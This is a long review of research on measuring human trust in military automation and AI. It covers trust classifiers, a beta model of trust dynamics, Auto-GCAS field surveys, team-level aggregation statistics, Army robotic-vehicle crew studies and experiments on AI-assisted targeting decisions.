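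The programme's best-known flights used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that an AI flew in dogfights while a human pilot stayed aboard for safety. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials called the results impressive but withheld details such as the AI's win/loss ratio on national security grounds. No trust measurements from these flights appear to be public. Outsiders would need both those measurements and data on the AI's performance to judge whether the pilots trusted it too much.

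### How accurate are trust classifiers?

In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (2024), Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues built a classifier from the drone experiment's eye-tracking data. They kept the 22 people whose CONS ratings varied enough, and split each person's ratings into high and low at that person's median. They mapped where the person had looked in the 30 seconds before each rating. For each person, they trained a model on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. The best model was 76% accurate.

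This model was probably useless, judging by its other figures. It identified 100% of the low-trust cases, and 76% of the cases it labelled "low trust" were correct. Since its overall accuracy was also 76%, it must have labelled practically every case as low trust. Always answering "low trust" would give the same score without an eye tracker. The other types of model did slightly worse, scoring between 70% and 74%. Gaze did tend to be more scattered before low ratings, as expected if people who distrust a system check more, but the pattern was too weak to classify individual ratings.

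Gibbs and colleagues also cite higher figures from EEG. Hu and colleagues combined EEG with skin conductance in driving scenarios and classified 71% of responses correctly, and Choo and Nam reached 94% in a system-monitoring task. Readers cannot interpret either percentage without knowing how the researchers split their data and how often the most common answer would have been right. Vogl and colleagues report 74% accuracy with cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on part of the data and test it on the rest. But their model predicted whether a handoff had been voluntary or forced, so the 74% does not show how accurately it could detect trust.

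A classifier can be highly accurate within one session by using features that have nothing to do with trust. Recordings made a few seconds apart are nearly identical, so if researchers split them at random into training and test sets, they are partly testing the classifier on nearly the same data it was trained on. If the automation always fails in the second half of a session, the classifier may detect tired eyes or a loosening electrode instead.

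Testing on new people, tasks and days exposes these shortcuts:

- **New people.** Gibbs and colleagues tried a model across participants, but it did not perform well. An army that used their approach would have to collect labelled data from every operator first. Richardson, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *Psychophysiological Models of Trust Workload, and Situation Awareness Can be Operator-Agnostic*, take the opposite view, that one model can serve different operators in real time.
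- **New tasks.** A map of someone's gaze depends on where the designers put the buttons. Gibbs and colleagues also tried describing only how spread out the gaze was, which might transfer better to other screens, but the best model again scored 76% and again labelled everything "low trust".
- **New days.** Vogl and colleagues' aviators had avoided caffeine for 16 hours and alcohol for 24, and had slept for about seven and a half hours on average. A crew on the third night of an operation may have had four hours' sleep and a lot of coffee, both of which affect the heart and the pupils.

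Accuracy also has to be very high if distrust is rare. Scielzo and Lin want cockpit displays that adapt when a pilot's trust is too high or too low. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of moments of trust and 90% of moments of distrust, and a pilot distrusts the system in 50 of 1,000 moments. The classifier will detect 45 of those moments and raise 95 false alarms in the other 950. About two-thirds of the changes to her display would be responses to distrust she did not feel.

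## Tracking trust over weeks and months

Most experiments on trust last an hour or two, but a pilot may fly with the same automated system for years, and her trust in it can change a lot over that time. Suppose two officers rate their trust in a planning system at 5 out of 7. One started at 3 and has gained confidence every week, while the other started at 7 and lost confidence last month, when the system sent a convoy towards a closed bridge. A single survey would not show that one officer's trust has risen and the other's has fallen.

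A survey's result can also depend on when it is given. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of students using GitHub Copilot, trust more often rose after first use and more often fell after extended use. Behaviour can change as well. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes an earlier four-week trial in which drivers using partial automation were more often distracted in the last two weeks than in the first two.

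Researchers track trust on two timescales. Within a session, they ask for a rating after each decision or every few seconds, as in the F-16 simulator study, so they can see how people react to a single error. Over months of service, they survey people occasionally and see the combined effect of experience, training, colleagues' stories and changes to the machine. Trust patterns found in an hour-long session may not hold over a year.

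### A model of how trust rises and falls

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modeled how trust changes within a session. They started from three findings in earlier research: a person's trust depends on their trust a moment earlier, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as people gain experience with the same machine.

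The model describes a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a beta distribution. This is a probability curve whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The predicted trust is the average of the curve:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success by the machine adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. These amounts and the starting values differ from person to person. For example, an operator might start with a = b = 2, with each success adding 1 to a and each failure adding 3 to b.

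| Point in the session | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 1 success | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| After 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After 1 failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| After 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

The first success raises trust by 0.10 and the tenth by only 0.01. A failure right after the tenth success takes 18 more successes to undo. After a longer run of successes, a failure lowers trust less. If the first failure came after 100 successes, trust would fall only from 0.98 to 0.95. If the machine's reliability stays the same, trust eventually settles at a fixed level, which is 0.75 for this operator and a machine that is right 90% of the time.

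Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. They had help from an automated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the participants rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated typical values from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which they had modified to use only the machine's record. They did not compare the model with the simple guess that trust stays at its last reported value, which might also do well once trust has settled.

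The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four people almost always reported very low trust, whatever the detector did. A group average would hide both patterns.

The model also omits factors that matter in military use. Mislabelling an empty lorry and mislabelling an ambulance both add 3 to b, although the second error is far more serious. The order of successes and failures does not affect the final figure, so an operator who sees the failure first and then ten successes also ends at 0.71. However, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites research on legal decisions in which the timing of errors did affect trust. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) proposes a rival model in which trust depends on how a robot's performance compares with what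 the person expected. Guo and Yang's operator learns only from her own experience. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of several people and robots, was inspired by online marketplaces, where buyers learn a seller's reputation from other buyers.

### Misplaced blame when results come late

Guo and Yang assume that the operator learns immediately whether the machine succeeded. A planning officer may wait weeks to find out, and several AI tools may have contributed to the plan. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a much shorter version of this situation. Their 26 participants, all video-game players, commanded a carrier group with five aircraft in a naval battle game. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend their own carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's.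 Each person played six games of up to seven minutes.

Scores depended mainly on when participants launched their defending aircraft. Launching them late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser favoured launching several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after a bad game, participants who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they defended the same way as before. They seem to have corrected the wrong part of the plan, which in the beta model would be like adding a failure to the wrong adviser's b.

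The evidence that participants blamed the wrong adviser is indirect. After every game, Parakh and Feigh asked participants how much they trusted each adviser, but did not analyse the answers. Some participants did change their defence, and those who had defended as the defence adviser favoured were among the most likely to change strategy after a bad game. The difficulty also varied from game to game in a set order, so participants may have changed tactics after a loss partly in response to a weaker or stronger opponent.

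A bad experience with one machine does not always lower people's opinions of others. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, the Air Force psychologist Joseph Lyons found no evidence that fighter pilots' bad experiences with one drone lowered their opinion of similar drones. It may be easier to tell which drone failed than which adviser was responsible for a lost battle. Researchers who follow a headquarters with several AI tools should therefore ask about each tool separately, and ask why a rating has fallen.

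### Three years with a system that prevents crashes

The US Air Force studied trust over a much longer period with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). When a fighter is about to hit the ground, Auto-GCAS takes control, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Ground collisions cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The Air Force began using the system in F-16s in September 2014. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those willing to leave it on.

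Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that their trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. Pilots did not want the system to take control when they were flying low on purpose. To find out how late it should act, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. A recovery that starts within this window is late enough not to annoy the pilot and early enough to save the aircraft.

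Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, describes the plan for a four-year field study of operational pilots, with a large survey and visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises three years of results from F-16 pilots:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
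| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Varied, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |
| Had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

Stories of saved aircraft did much to raise trust. Lyons calls the video-recorded rescue of a student pilot the tipping point in the second year, and by the third year the video was "kind of legendary". Few pilots had been saved by the system themselves. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots since 2014. Trust was very high in the third year, even though about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation. Their trust must have come largely from training and from other pilots' experiences, which the beta model does not include.

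False activations damaged trust less than the model would predict. Early errors caused uncertainty, but Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots attributed faults to hardware problems. In the second year, pilots grew concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation. In the third year, trust was very high even though the fix had not yet arrived. Lyons notes that by then pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over it. False activations may reduce trust less when pilots can explain them.

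High trust is not necessarily appropriate, however. In 2015, Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use the arrows on their display, which move together as a ground collision approaches, to fly closer to the ground and take more risks. By the third year, units had made the arrows part of their training and operations for strafing (attacking ground targets with the aircraft's gun). That could be sensible use of better information or the start of over-reliance. Lyons's summary includes no figures on how low pilots flew or how often they switched the system off, so it doesn't show which is the case.

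### What can distort a long study

The Auto-GCAS survey sample fell by 46% in two years, and Lyons does not say how many pilots took part more than once. Average trust can rise even if no pilot's trust changes, because some pilots move to other posts or stop answering the survey. If 60 of 100 pilots rate their trust at 6 and the other 40 rate it at 3, the average is 4.8. If half of the less trusting group then leaves the sample, the average rises to 5.25. New arrivals also change the average. By the third year, Auto-GCAS was part of the pilot curriculum, so new pilots may never have experienced the confusion of the first year.

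Researchers can deal with much of this by giving each person a code and reporting separately on those who stayed throughout. Without codes, they can only compare groups. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) combined seven years of surveys on vehicle automation in which some households had answered more than once, and kept one randomly chosen response per household. This stops frequent respondents from counting several times, but discards the only data on how a household's views changed.

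Answering a trust questionnaire repeatedly can change people's answers. A pilot who gave a 5 last time may give another 5 to seem consistent, or the questions may make her watch the system more critically. To measure this effect, researchers can survey a randomly chosen group only at the end and compare their answers with those of people surveyed every time. A single trust score can also hide opposite trends. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study with three rounds of questions, people came to see AI as more reliable while their ratings of its data safety fell.

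Software updates are harder to handle because they can replace the system under study. Suppose the operator from the earlier example has used a system that was right 80 times out of 100. Under the beta model, her trust is 0.57. An update then makes the system faultless. If she regards it as the same system, 20 successes raise her trust only to 0.62. Her trust reaches 0.92 after the same 20 successes if she regards it as a new system and starts afresh. Researchers therefore need to record which version each person used and whether she knew that it had changed. The Auto-GCAS researchers faced a further complication because they shared their findings with engineers, who used them to improve the system.

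The operators' skills may change too. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI despite recognising its imperfections. It points out that such studies do not show whether people can still reason well without the AI. If an officer's judgement gets worse, following the AI becomes the better choice more often, so her reliance could look more appropriate only because her skill has declined.

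### Designs that separate the causes

One solution is to introduce the system in stages. Suppose an army randomly assigns 12 battalions to receive an AI tool, four in January, four in May and four in September. By October, the groups have nine, five and one months of experience. Because the order is random, experience is a likely explanation for any steady difference in trust between them. If ratings jump in all the groups in the same month, the cause is more likely to be an update or news, such as a rescue video. With only 12 battalions, however, one enthusiastic commander could distort the result, and soldiers who transfer between battalions will make the groups harder to compare.

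Researchers can also repeat a fixed reference task after every update. For example, they could save 200 cases with the AI's original advice, including planted errors, and give operators a different 40 each time so nobody remembers the answers. If operators accept 30% of the wrong advice in January and 45% in July, they have become less careful, because the saved advice has not changed. A second set of cases with advice from the updated system would show how they respond to the new version, and a third set with no advice would show whether their own skill has declined. *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception* reports similar civilian research, a driving-simulator study of whether people's discomfort with automated driving was stable after a year. The weakness of reference tasks is that operators know they are being tested.

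To measure trust during ordinary work, researchers need to ask people about it soon after the event. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) had to rely on hindsight in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. Two test pilots and three engineers watched recordings from about 200 hours of Canadian tests, flown between 2021 and 2023, of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. They estimated how much they had trusted the autopilot at each moment and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. The trust they needed was highest during landing. Separating the two estimates is useful because a pilot may take control when the risk rises even if her trust has not fallen. But the crew inferred their trust partly from when the pilot had switched the autopilot off, so the estimates cannot show whether low trust leads pilots to switch it off.

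An event-triggered survey collects ratings while the event is fresh in the operator's memory. Software sends her two or three questions after an Auto-GCAS activation, a rejected recommendation or an error she reports. Researchers should also send the questions at random quiet moments, because otherwise they will hear mostly about failures and underestimate everyday trust. Some accepted recommendations should trigger the questions too, or operators will learn to avoid them by accepting whatever the AI suggests.

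## Measuring trust in crews, staffs and headquarters

Suppose a captain in a headquarters asks a language model how many enemy battalions are near a river crossing and gets the answer "two, possibly three". A major shortens this to "two" when editing the captain's summary. A colonel puts the figure on a slide, and the commander plans the crossing around it. The commander has relied on the model without knowing that anyone used it, so asking him how much he trusts it would reveal very little about that reliance.

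A headquarters' reliance therefore cannot be calculated by averaging its members' trust or skill. Suppose the captain, the major and the colonel each catch 40% of the model's errors when researchers test them alone. If all three check the text independently, about 22% of the errors reach the commander (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the major and the colonel skip the check because they assume the captain has done it, 60% get through, even though the individual scores are the same. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, tell military evaluators that they cannot predict a team's performance from what they know about its members, and must measure the team as well.

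### Four levels of trust

Researchers can study trust and reliance at four levels:

- **Individual:** what one officer thinks of an AI system and does with its output.
- **Pair:** how two people affect each other's reliance, as when an editor skips a check because she trusts the analyst.
- **Team:** how a vehicle crew or staff section with a shared task uses the system.
- **Organisation:** how the whole headquarters uses it, including its rules about who may query a model and who must approve the result.

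Individual trust and organisational reliance can conflict. If standing orders require every intelligence report to go through an AI summariser, the headquarters relies on the summariser even if no one there trusts it.

### Turning ratings into a team score

The easiest way to measure a team's trust is to average its members' ratings. *Data Aggregation in Team Research* distinguishes two kinds of team property that need different treatment. A *reflective* property is one the members share, such as a common view that the planning system is sound, so their ratings should agree. A *formative* property combines members' separate contributions, which can differ. For example, the intelligence officer may trust the system's maps while the supply officer doubts its fuel estimates. Their ratings need not agree, but the researcher has to justify how she combines them.

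A common measure of agreement is r<sub>wg</sub>, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance that random answers would have:

r<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

On a seven-point scale, random answers have a variance of 4. Researchers often look for an r<sub>wg</sub> of at least 0.7 before they use an average. Here are three imaginary staffs of five:

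| Staff | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest | r<sub>wg</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.88 |
| K | 2, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.25 |
| L | 2, 2, 7, 7, 7 | 5 | 2.7 | 2 | 0 |

The formula gives L a negative value, which researchers usually report as 0. Only J's average describes a shared view, because K has one sceptic and L is split into two camps.

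The lowest rating matters most when one person can block the AI's output. If K's sceptic has to approve every fuel figure, her doubts may decide how much the staff relies on the system. The most trusting member may matter more for over-reliance, especially if he is the one who queries the model and nobody checks his work.

Agreement within a team can also mislead, because it may not be specific to that team. If every officer in the army rates the system at 5, any five officers from different teams will agree too. Researchers therefore also calculate the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that lies between teams. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors*, a civilian survey of 546 Swedish pharmacies, staff within each pharmacy agreed quite well about teamwork (an average r<sub>wg</sub> of 0.82), but only 19% of the variation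 lay between pharmacies.

*Identifying the structure of within‐team variance in ratings of team constructs* analysed 20,183 people in 4,313 teams and found that team members' ratings often agree less than researchers would like. It also found that a small proportion of members may influence some team ratings more than researchers had thought. In a headquarters, those members could be the senior ones, whose opinions others may repeat.

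### Pairs of cadets with a robotic gun vehicle

The US Army Research Laboratory has tried to measure trust in crews that control armed robotic vehicles. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2020), pairs of West Point cadets operated a simulated vehicle called Wingman from a command vehicle. One cadet, the mobility operator, could steer the Wingman or let it drive itself. The other, the lethality operator, aimed and fired with help from software that found and tracked targets. A retired master gunner from the research team played the commander, and the simulation filled the other two crew positions. The team recruited 48 cadets, but absences, technical faults and lack of time reduced the sample to 12 pairs.

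After five minutes of training and a practice run, each pair did two exercises of five engagements. Targets stayed in view for 100 seconds in the first exercise and for the Army's standard 50 seconds in the second. The researchers scored the gunnery, gave questionnaires on trust, readiness, stress and workload, and recorded voices, faces, heart activity and sweat.

Crews averaged 61 points out of 100 in the first exercise and 65 in the second, below the 70 an engagement needed to qualify. Some crews' scores changed much more, with one rising from 53 to 96 and another falling from 79 to 38. Most ratings of readiness, confidence and trust averaged between 5.3 and 5.8 out of 7, but trust in the weapon's automation averaged only 4.4 among lethality operators and 4.6 among mobility operators.

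Schaefer and colleagues inferred that the crews were cohesive because the two roles gave similar average ratings and because answers to different questions tended to rise and fall together. Neither result shows that partners agreed. If the mobility operator in one crew rates her trust at 6 and the lethality operator rates his at 2, and the ratings are reversed in another crew, both roles average 4 even though the partners in each crew are four points apart. Comparing partners' ratings directly would have been a better test.

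In the second exercise, crews that hit targets faster reported more trust in the weapon's automation (a correlation of −0.63 between hit time and trust). The paper describes this correlation as significant but reports a p-value of .060, when the value for 12 crews should be about .03. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to −0.88. The cadets rated their trust after shooting, so success may have raised it.

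Using a researcher as commander made the crews easier to compare, but he did most of the talking, so the researchers could not usefully analyse who spoke to whom. Instead, they used the recordings to time the crews. The average time from detecting a target to hitting it fell from 49 seconds in the first engagement to 21 in the last, which probably reflects practice more than trust.

### Live fire at Fort Carson

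The laboratory used similar measures in the field in 2020, at Fort Carson in Colorado. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 soldiers from one platoon. Eight were operators and gunners for robotic vehicles, and four crewed the two armoured vehicles used to control the robots. Four robotic-vehicle crews fired live ammunition in seven engagements. Three crews scored between 600 and 685 out of 700, and the least experienced scored 299.

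Trust was much lower than the scores might suggest, and it differed by role:

| Average rating | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in cameras and similar systems (0–100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Robotic vehicle is trustworthy (1–7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Robotic vehicle is safe (1–7) | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Robotic vehicle's autonomous capability (1–7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |

A crew average would hide this gap, though some of it may be due to chance because there were so few soldiers in each role. The soldiers did many tasks by hand, so a high gunnery score is not evidence that a crew relied on the automation. In discussions afterwards, the soldiers mentioned safety and reliability. The vehicles also had a speed limit when driving themselves.

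In the study by Brewer and colleagues, gunners distrusted the self-driving function although they had never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them, but the gunners may also have seen the vehicle go wrong themselves. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking each gunner to rate their trust privately right after a run and again after the crew has talked. If the gunners' ratings move towards the operator's only after the conversation, influence is the more likely cause.

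Brewer and colleagues also counted types of words in transcripts of four runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", generally made up 6–8% of what crews said, but about 4% in the run with the lowest score. The researchers think such words could indicate how well a team is functioning, and perhaps its trust. Four runs are too few to tell, and a crew that is slow to find targets has less to say about seeing them, however much it trusts the vehicle.

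### One crew and 300 variables

A later simulator study collected far more data from a single crew. In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) analysed 17 scenarios in which six soldiers, joined by a seventh in the second week, controlled one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones. The soldiers answered separate questionnaires on trust in teammates and trust in automation, and the researchers compared the answers with about 300 physiological and behavioural variables.

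Soldiers' trust in their teammates was related to how much they said, and their trust in automation was related to how many adjectives they used. But testing each of the 300 variables once at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 15 significant results even if none of the variables were related to trust. The study is exploratory, and its findings are best treated as hypotheses to test on other crews.

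Crowell and colleagues also dropped the statement "some people hold back relevant information in this team" from the teammate questionnaire because answers to it did not correlate with answers to the others. Dropping it makes the combined score more consistent, but it may be the most useful statement on the form in a headquarters where officers do not mention that a paragraph came from an AI.

### The Army's trust toolkit

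*Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a software package that draws on this programme's research. The first version offers about 40 questionnaires and three ways to analyse communication. One shows who is speaking on each radio network and how much. Another counts words in categories such as anger. The third treats the team as a network and calculates statistics such as *betweenness centrality*, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. If all messages between the intelligence and planning sections pass through one captain, her score will be high.

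Neubauer and colleagues argue, plausibly, that information flows well only if such people and their teammates trust each other. But the score does not measure trust. A chief of staff talks to everyone because the job requires it, and two officers may say little to each other because they trust each other's work or because they have stopped cooperating. The toolkit's developers say they have not yet fully validated the communication measures.

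The display shows high trust in green and low trust in red, so a crew that completely trusts a faulty system would appear green. The developers recognise this and may later use green for appropriate trust, which would require data on how well the system performs. *Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams* (Brewer, 2023) reports that, by October 2023, a module for heart data was in progress and modules for eye tracking and facial expressions were still to come. A companion tool replays missions for crews to review. The toolkit's intended users include commanding officers, so soldiers have reason to be careful in their answers.

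### Tracing one output from query to decision

Researchers can find out whether the model's estimate of "two, possibly three" battalions affected the commander's plan by tracing it through the headquarters. Questionnaires and radio traffic cannot show this. At each step, researchers record the wording, who changed it, what that person checked, and whether the next person knew that it came from an AI. They need observers as well as system logs, because an officer may pass on a figure aloud.

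Planted errors turn the trace into a measurement. Suppose researchers plant 20 errors in the model's answers to the captain:

| Officer | Errors received | Errors removed | Errors passed on | Passed on with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 20 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Major | 12 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Colonel | 11 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

In the table, half of the errors reach the commander, compared with the 22% that three independent checks would let through. The major and the colonel caught almost no errors, possibly because much of what they received no longer carried a label. A rule that the label must stay on might help more than further training for the captain.

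A trace can show that a claim reached the commander, but not that it changed his decision. He may already have expected two battalions. To test this, researchers can ask him to write down his estimate before the briefing, or give the same problem to a second staff that doesn't have the model.

### Civilian quiz teams with AI advisers

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured reliance in teams directly, though the participants were civilians playing a quiz. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, which chose AI teammates from 16 systems. In one part of the game, teams followed the two-step procedure, agreeing on each answer and getting advice from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores. The researchers recorded 1,440 such decisions.

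The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When a team was wrong at first and an AI supplied the right answer, the team failed to correct itself 3.9% of the time. When a team was right at first, the AIs misled it 1.7% of the time.

These low rates partly reflect how often the teams had no firm view. Teams that were confident in a wrong answer missed 16.9% of their chances, while unsure teams missed 1.1%. Teams did worst when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. They kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases, though there were only 31 such cases. A headquarters that consults two models could make the same mistake if it treats one model's agreement as confirmation.

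A team measure can miss what individual members knew. Gor and colleagues recorded one agreed first answer per team, so their data leave out any player who knew the right answer but lost the argument. A military study could record this by having each officer write down an answer before the discussion. It would also have to account for rank and for people who never see the AI's output, whereas quiz players see it together.

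### Why 240 officers may count as 36

Officers in one headquarters share a commander, equipment and rumours, so their answers tend to be alike. Each additional officer therefore provides less new information than a stranger would. Researchers estimate the number of independent people that a sample is worth with this formula:

effective sample size = number of people ÷ [1 + (people per headquarters − 1) × intraclass correlation]

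With 12 headquarters of 20 people and an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 240 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 36. Correlations in the Swedish pharmacies ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, depending on the question, which would give the same 240 officers an effective sample size of 136 to 45. Opinions of management were the most clustered, and trust in an AI system that a commander has promoted might cluster similarly.

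Statistical power falls most when researchers apply a treatment to whole headquarters. If six of the 12 receive a new training course and six do not, the study has only 12 independent units. The course would have to change trust ratings by about one standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 240 unrelated people, a change of 0.36 standard deviations would be enough.

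Surveying more people in each headquarters hardly helps. Even with 100 in each, the smallest detectable effect would still be about one standard deviation. Spreading the same 240 people across 24 headquarters would reduce it to about 0.73, but few armies can spare that many headquarters for an experiment.

The quiz study's 1,440 decisions are clustered too, since they came from only nine teams.

### What a few teams can show

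Some comparisons can't provide convincing evidence with very few teams. If researchers had randomly given a new display to two of the four Fort Carson crews, they could have chosen the two in only six ways. Even if both crews with the display had outscored both crews without it, a gap that clear, in favor of either pair, would occur one time in three if the display had no effect.

Comparing each team with itself is more efficient, because lasting differences between teams cancel out. Each of the 12 headquarters could work some days with labels on AI-written passages and some days without, in random order. If at least 10 of the 12 caught more planted errors with the labels, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance (p = .04). However, staff who have worked with labels may stay more suspicious after the labels are removed.

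Researchers can also label a random half of the AI's passages within one headquarters and compare how many errors remain in the labelled and unlabelled passages. This can produce a firm result about that headquarters, but it cannot show whether another would behave the same way.

Tracing one unlabelled error from a captain's query to a commander's order is enough to show that a headquarters' checks can fail and to identify the officers who let the error through. Estimating how often this happens would take many more traces.

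## Experiments that raise the stakes or the stress

Suppose a captain reviews 50 AI-drafted plans in a classroom and accepts them all, including ten with planted errors. She distrusts the system, but accepting a bad plan has no consequences for her and she wants to finish before lunch. Under Lee and See's definition, a person can trust a system only when she is vulnerable to it, so her acceptances may not measure trust at all. Recruiting more captains would only give a more precise estimate of how people behave when nothing is at risk.

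The objection also applies to comparisons between people. In combat, this captain might check every line while a colleague who trusts the system accepts its drafts. In the classroom, both accept every draft, so a researcher would find no link between trust and reliance. This could explain some of the weak links found in earlier studies, such as the study of 17 Army aviators.

Chancey and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They told some participants that poor performance would extend the session without extra pay. Trust helped to explain how an aid's errors affected compliance with it in that group, but not in the group without the threat. Experiments by Bustamante and by Wiczorek and Manzey, which did not vary the risk, also found no such role for trust. However, Wiczorek and Manzey apparently paid participants according to their performance, so those participants did have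 something to lose.

Vulnerability also varies in degree. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker conclude in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* that people need trust only when a risk exists or they perceive one. An officer who would be embarrassed to miss an error in front of her peers therefore has some reason to care whether the system is right. The practical question is how much her behaviour would change if she had more to lose.

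### What war adds

War differs from a classroom in several ways, and each could plausibly push reliance up or down:

| What war adds | Why an officer might rely less on AI | Why she might rely more on it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to herself | A mistake could kill her, so she checks | Fear makes it hard to think, so she takes the first answer offered |
| Responsibility for deaths | She wants to be certain before approving a strike | She can share the blame with the machine |
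| Legal and career liability | She may have to justify advice she cannot explain | Overruling a system that proves right is hard to defend |
| Fatigue | She falls back on familiar manual drills | Checking takes effort |
| An enemy who deceives | The AI may have fallen for a decoy | The evidence she would check may be fake too |
| Irreversible outcomes | She waits for more information | Waiting may be irreversible too, if a missile is on its way |

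These are only hypotheses. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, call the sharing of blame "moral buffering", a way for people to avoid guilt by deferring to a machine. Researchers can simulate danger and fatigue to some extent, but they cannot make a participant responsible for a real death.

### Imagined consequences

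The easiest way to raise the stakes in an experiment is to describe a more dangerous scenario. Perkins and colleagues gave people an automated route planner and varied the driving hazards in the scenario. People relied on the planner less when the hazards were greater. Lyons and Stokes found the opposite in a military navigation task, where people relied more on an automated tool and less on a human adviser when an attack was more likely. But the adviser gave no reasons, and in the high-risk condition the adviser's route always contradicted the record of past attacks, so participants may simply have been following the evidence.

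*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is a much larger study in which the stakes were described to participants. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. It appears to be the study that the law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* outlines their plan for a survey experiment in which personnel would assess simulated targets using intelligence from either an AI or human analysts.

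Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI. The gap was especially large when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). It disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

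The important result is that the gap in approval between strikes based on human intelligence and those based on the AI's grew. High collateral damage should make people refuse more strikes in both cases, because the law forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. But suppose approval fell from 70% to 50% with human intelligence and from 65% to 35% with the AI's. The gap would have grown from 5 points to 15, which would show that the stakes affected people's view of the AI in particular.

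Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that comparing approval rates tests automation bias only indirectly. An officer could approve fewer of the AI's strikes than a human analyst's but still overlook contrary evidence in the ones she approves. The lower approval rate is not necessarily under-reliance either, since a lower rate would be appropriate if the intelligence from the AI were worse.

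The participants were also making decisions about imaginary civilians. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether they behaved differently because researchers were watching, and contrasted the result with reports from Gaza of operators approving an AI's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Another reader's summary suggests that only the second experiment included the detailed information. If so, other differences between the two experiments might have helped close the gap.

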